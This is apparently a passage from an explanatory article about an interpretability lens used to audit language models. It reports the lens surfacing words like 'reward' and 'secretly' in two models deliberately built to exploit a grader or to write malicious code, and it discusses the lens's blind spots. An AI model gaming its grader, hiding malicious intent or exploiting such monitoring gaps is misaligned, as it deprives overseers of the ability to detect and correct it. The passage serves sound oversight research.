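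The researchers had no known answer to check the lens against for the deployed model, but they did for two models with planted faults. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the flaws of an automatic grader, and "secretly" and "trick" in one disposed to write malicious code. These words would give an auditor a good lead, although "trick" alone would not be enough to identify what the model was doing.

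Most of what a model computes lies outside the representations that the lens can read. According to Anthropic, a model prevented from using those representations still produces fluent, grammatical text and recalls simple facts, but loses its more complex reasoning. If a vault predictor forecast tampering as automatically as a language model chooses a verb ending, the lens might not show that forecast.

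The lens also detects only concepts that have their own token. Sentences can express more concepts, but a verbaliser trained on human text will tend to describe an unfamiliar concept as the nearest familiar one, and its reader will not notice the substitution. People could coin a word for such a concept and learn its use from examples, much as grandmasters learned AlphaZero's chess concepts from positions. Overseers could then ask whether the word applied to a plan, though they might struggle to check that they had understood the word.
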